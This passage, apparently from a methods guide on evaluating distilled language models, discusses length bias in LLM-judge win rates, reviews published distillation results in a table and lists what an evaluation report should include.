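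If the overlap in length is poor, the team should report the counts and rely mainly on the comparison with the concise baseline to judge how the models compare at equal length. That comparison provides a pair of similar length for nearly every prompt, although the instruction to be concise may have changed the baseline's content. The team can omit the corrected win rate, or label it an extrapolation and give the range from the different fits.

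### A published comparison

Published distillation studies often leave out some of the information this procedure needs. *DistiLLM-2* (2025) averages its judge's results over both orders and states that answers could have at most 512 tokens, but it compares its models with fixed outside opponents. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduced GAD, the critic-based method described earlier. Human raters preferred GAD's students to the same models before distillation in most comparisons. But the main results don't include answer lengths, and the researchers chose among saved versions of each student by GPT-4o score, as long as the length was "within an acceptable range". Choosing this way favours whatever raises the judge's score, which may include length.

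Cui and colleagues give more detail, reporting average lengths, results from two judges and scores on checkable tasks. The table compares their 1.5B student before and after SFT on GPT-5-Chat's answers.

| Measure | Before distillation | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 317.8 | 310.4 |
| Outscored the reference, Qwen2.5-72B as judge | 4.8% | 18.8% |
| Outscored the reference, gpt-oss-120B as judge | 43.4% | 46.8% |
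| Accuracy on 500 mathematics problems | 46.4% | 39.8% |

A preference for longer answers can't easily explain the higher judge scores, because the student's answers became slightly shorter. The average lengths are so close that a comparison with the concise baseline would add little, though the lengths on individual prompts could still differ. The change in the first judge's scores is too large to be chance, but the change in the second judge's scores could be noise.

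The student solved 33 fewer mathematics problems after SFT (p-value about 0.04 if we treat the two runs as separate samples). A team that relied only on the judge's chat results would have missed this loss and concluded that SFT improved the student. Very little of the training data was mathematical, which may explain the loss.

The comparison between the student and its baseline is also indirect, because the judge scores each model's answer against a reference and never compares the two models' answers with each other. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, also wrote the reference answers, and it may give higher scores to answers in its own style. The judge's prompt includes level of detail as a factor to consider, which could favour longer answers. Human readers compared students trained by different methods, but did not compare the students with their baselines.

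The reported win rates count only outright wins, so two equally good models that often tied would both score well below 50%. This may be one reason the two judges' figures before distillation are so far apart.

The published intervals are too narrow for judging whether the results would hold on new prompts. Cui and colleagues repeated the judging with five random seeds while keeping the answers fixed. For the larger 3B student after SFT, this gave an interval of 18.2% to 18.8%. Sampling error with 479 prompts gives an interval of roughly 15% to 22%.

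Length matters more for the 3B student trained with GAD, whose average answer grew from 339 tokens to 438. With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, the share of prompts on which the student outscored the reference rose from 11.9% to 25.1%, but with gpt-oss-120B it rose only from 49.5% to 50.1%. The larger gain may reflect Qwen2.5-72B's bias toward longer answers, or a real improvement that gpt-oss-120B didn't detect. Controlling for length here means prompting the baseline to write longer answers, of about 440 tokens. Without that control, the result is weak evidence that GAD improved the quality of the student's answers.

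Another of their experiments shows that a student can win more often while its average score falls. The 1.5B student learned from a different teacher, Doubao-Seed-2.0, which had been told to think step by step. The student's win rate rose from 4.8% to 19.2%, but its average score relative to the reference fell from 41.9 to 39.9, so its other answers must have got worse.

### What to report

A reader needs enough information to tell which explanations the team has ruled out:

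- The lengths of all three sets of answers, including the average, the spread and the share of prompts on which the student wrote less. The report should name the tokenizer, say whether the count includes the reasoning trace, and give the output limit and how many answers reached it. A limit that cuts off more of the baseline's answers than the student's would favour the student.
- The judge's exact version, its full prompt and its score on expansion pairs with a similar length ratio.
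- The order of the answers, how often the two orders disagreed, and how ties count.
- The instruction used for the concise baseline, and how closely its answers matched the student's in length.
- Raw win rates for all three comparisons, along with the average margin if the judge gives scores.
- The corrected win rate, if the overlap supports one, with the number of pairs of similar length. In *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025), most training methods raised the raw win rate on AlpacaEval, but many of them lowered the corrected one. Either figure alone would have given a misleading picture.
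- Intervals that reflect the choice of prompts, as well as any variation between runs of the judge.
- Results from checkable tasks before and after training, and from the human sample, with the instructions the readers received.

For the first student in the example, the main results would fit in a short paragraph:

The student's answers averaged 300 tokens and the ordinary baseline's averaged 400. The student's answer was at least 10% shorter on 740 of 800 prompts. The two answers were similar in length on only 48 prompts, too few to estimate a length-corrected win rate. The student won 40% of comparisons with the ordinary baseline (95% interval 37–43%) and 54% with a concise baseline whose answers were about as long as the student's (51–57%). The concise baseline won 36% of comparisons with the ordinary one (33–39%). On 500 checkable problems, the student scored 71% and the ordinary baseline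 72% (interval for the difference −4 to +2 points).
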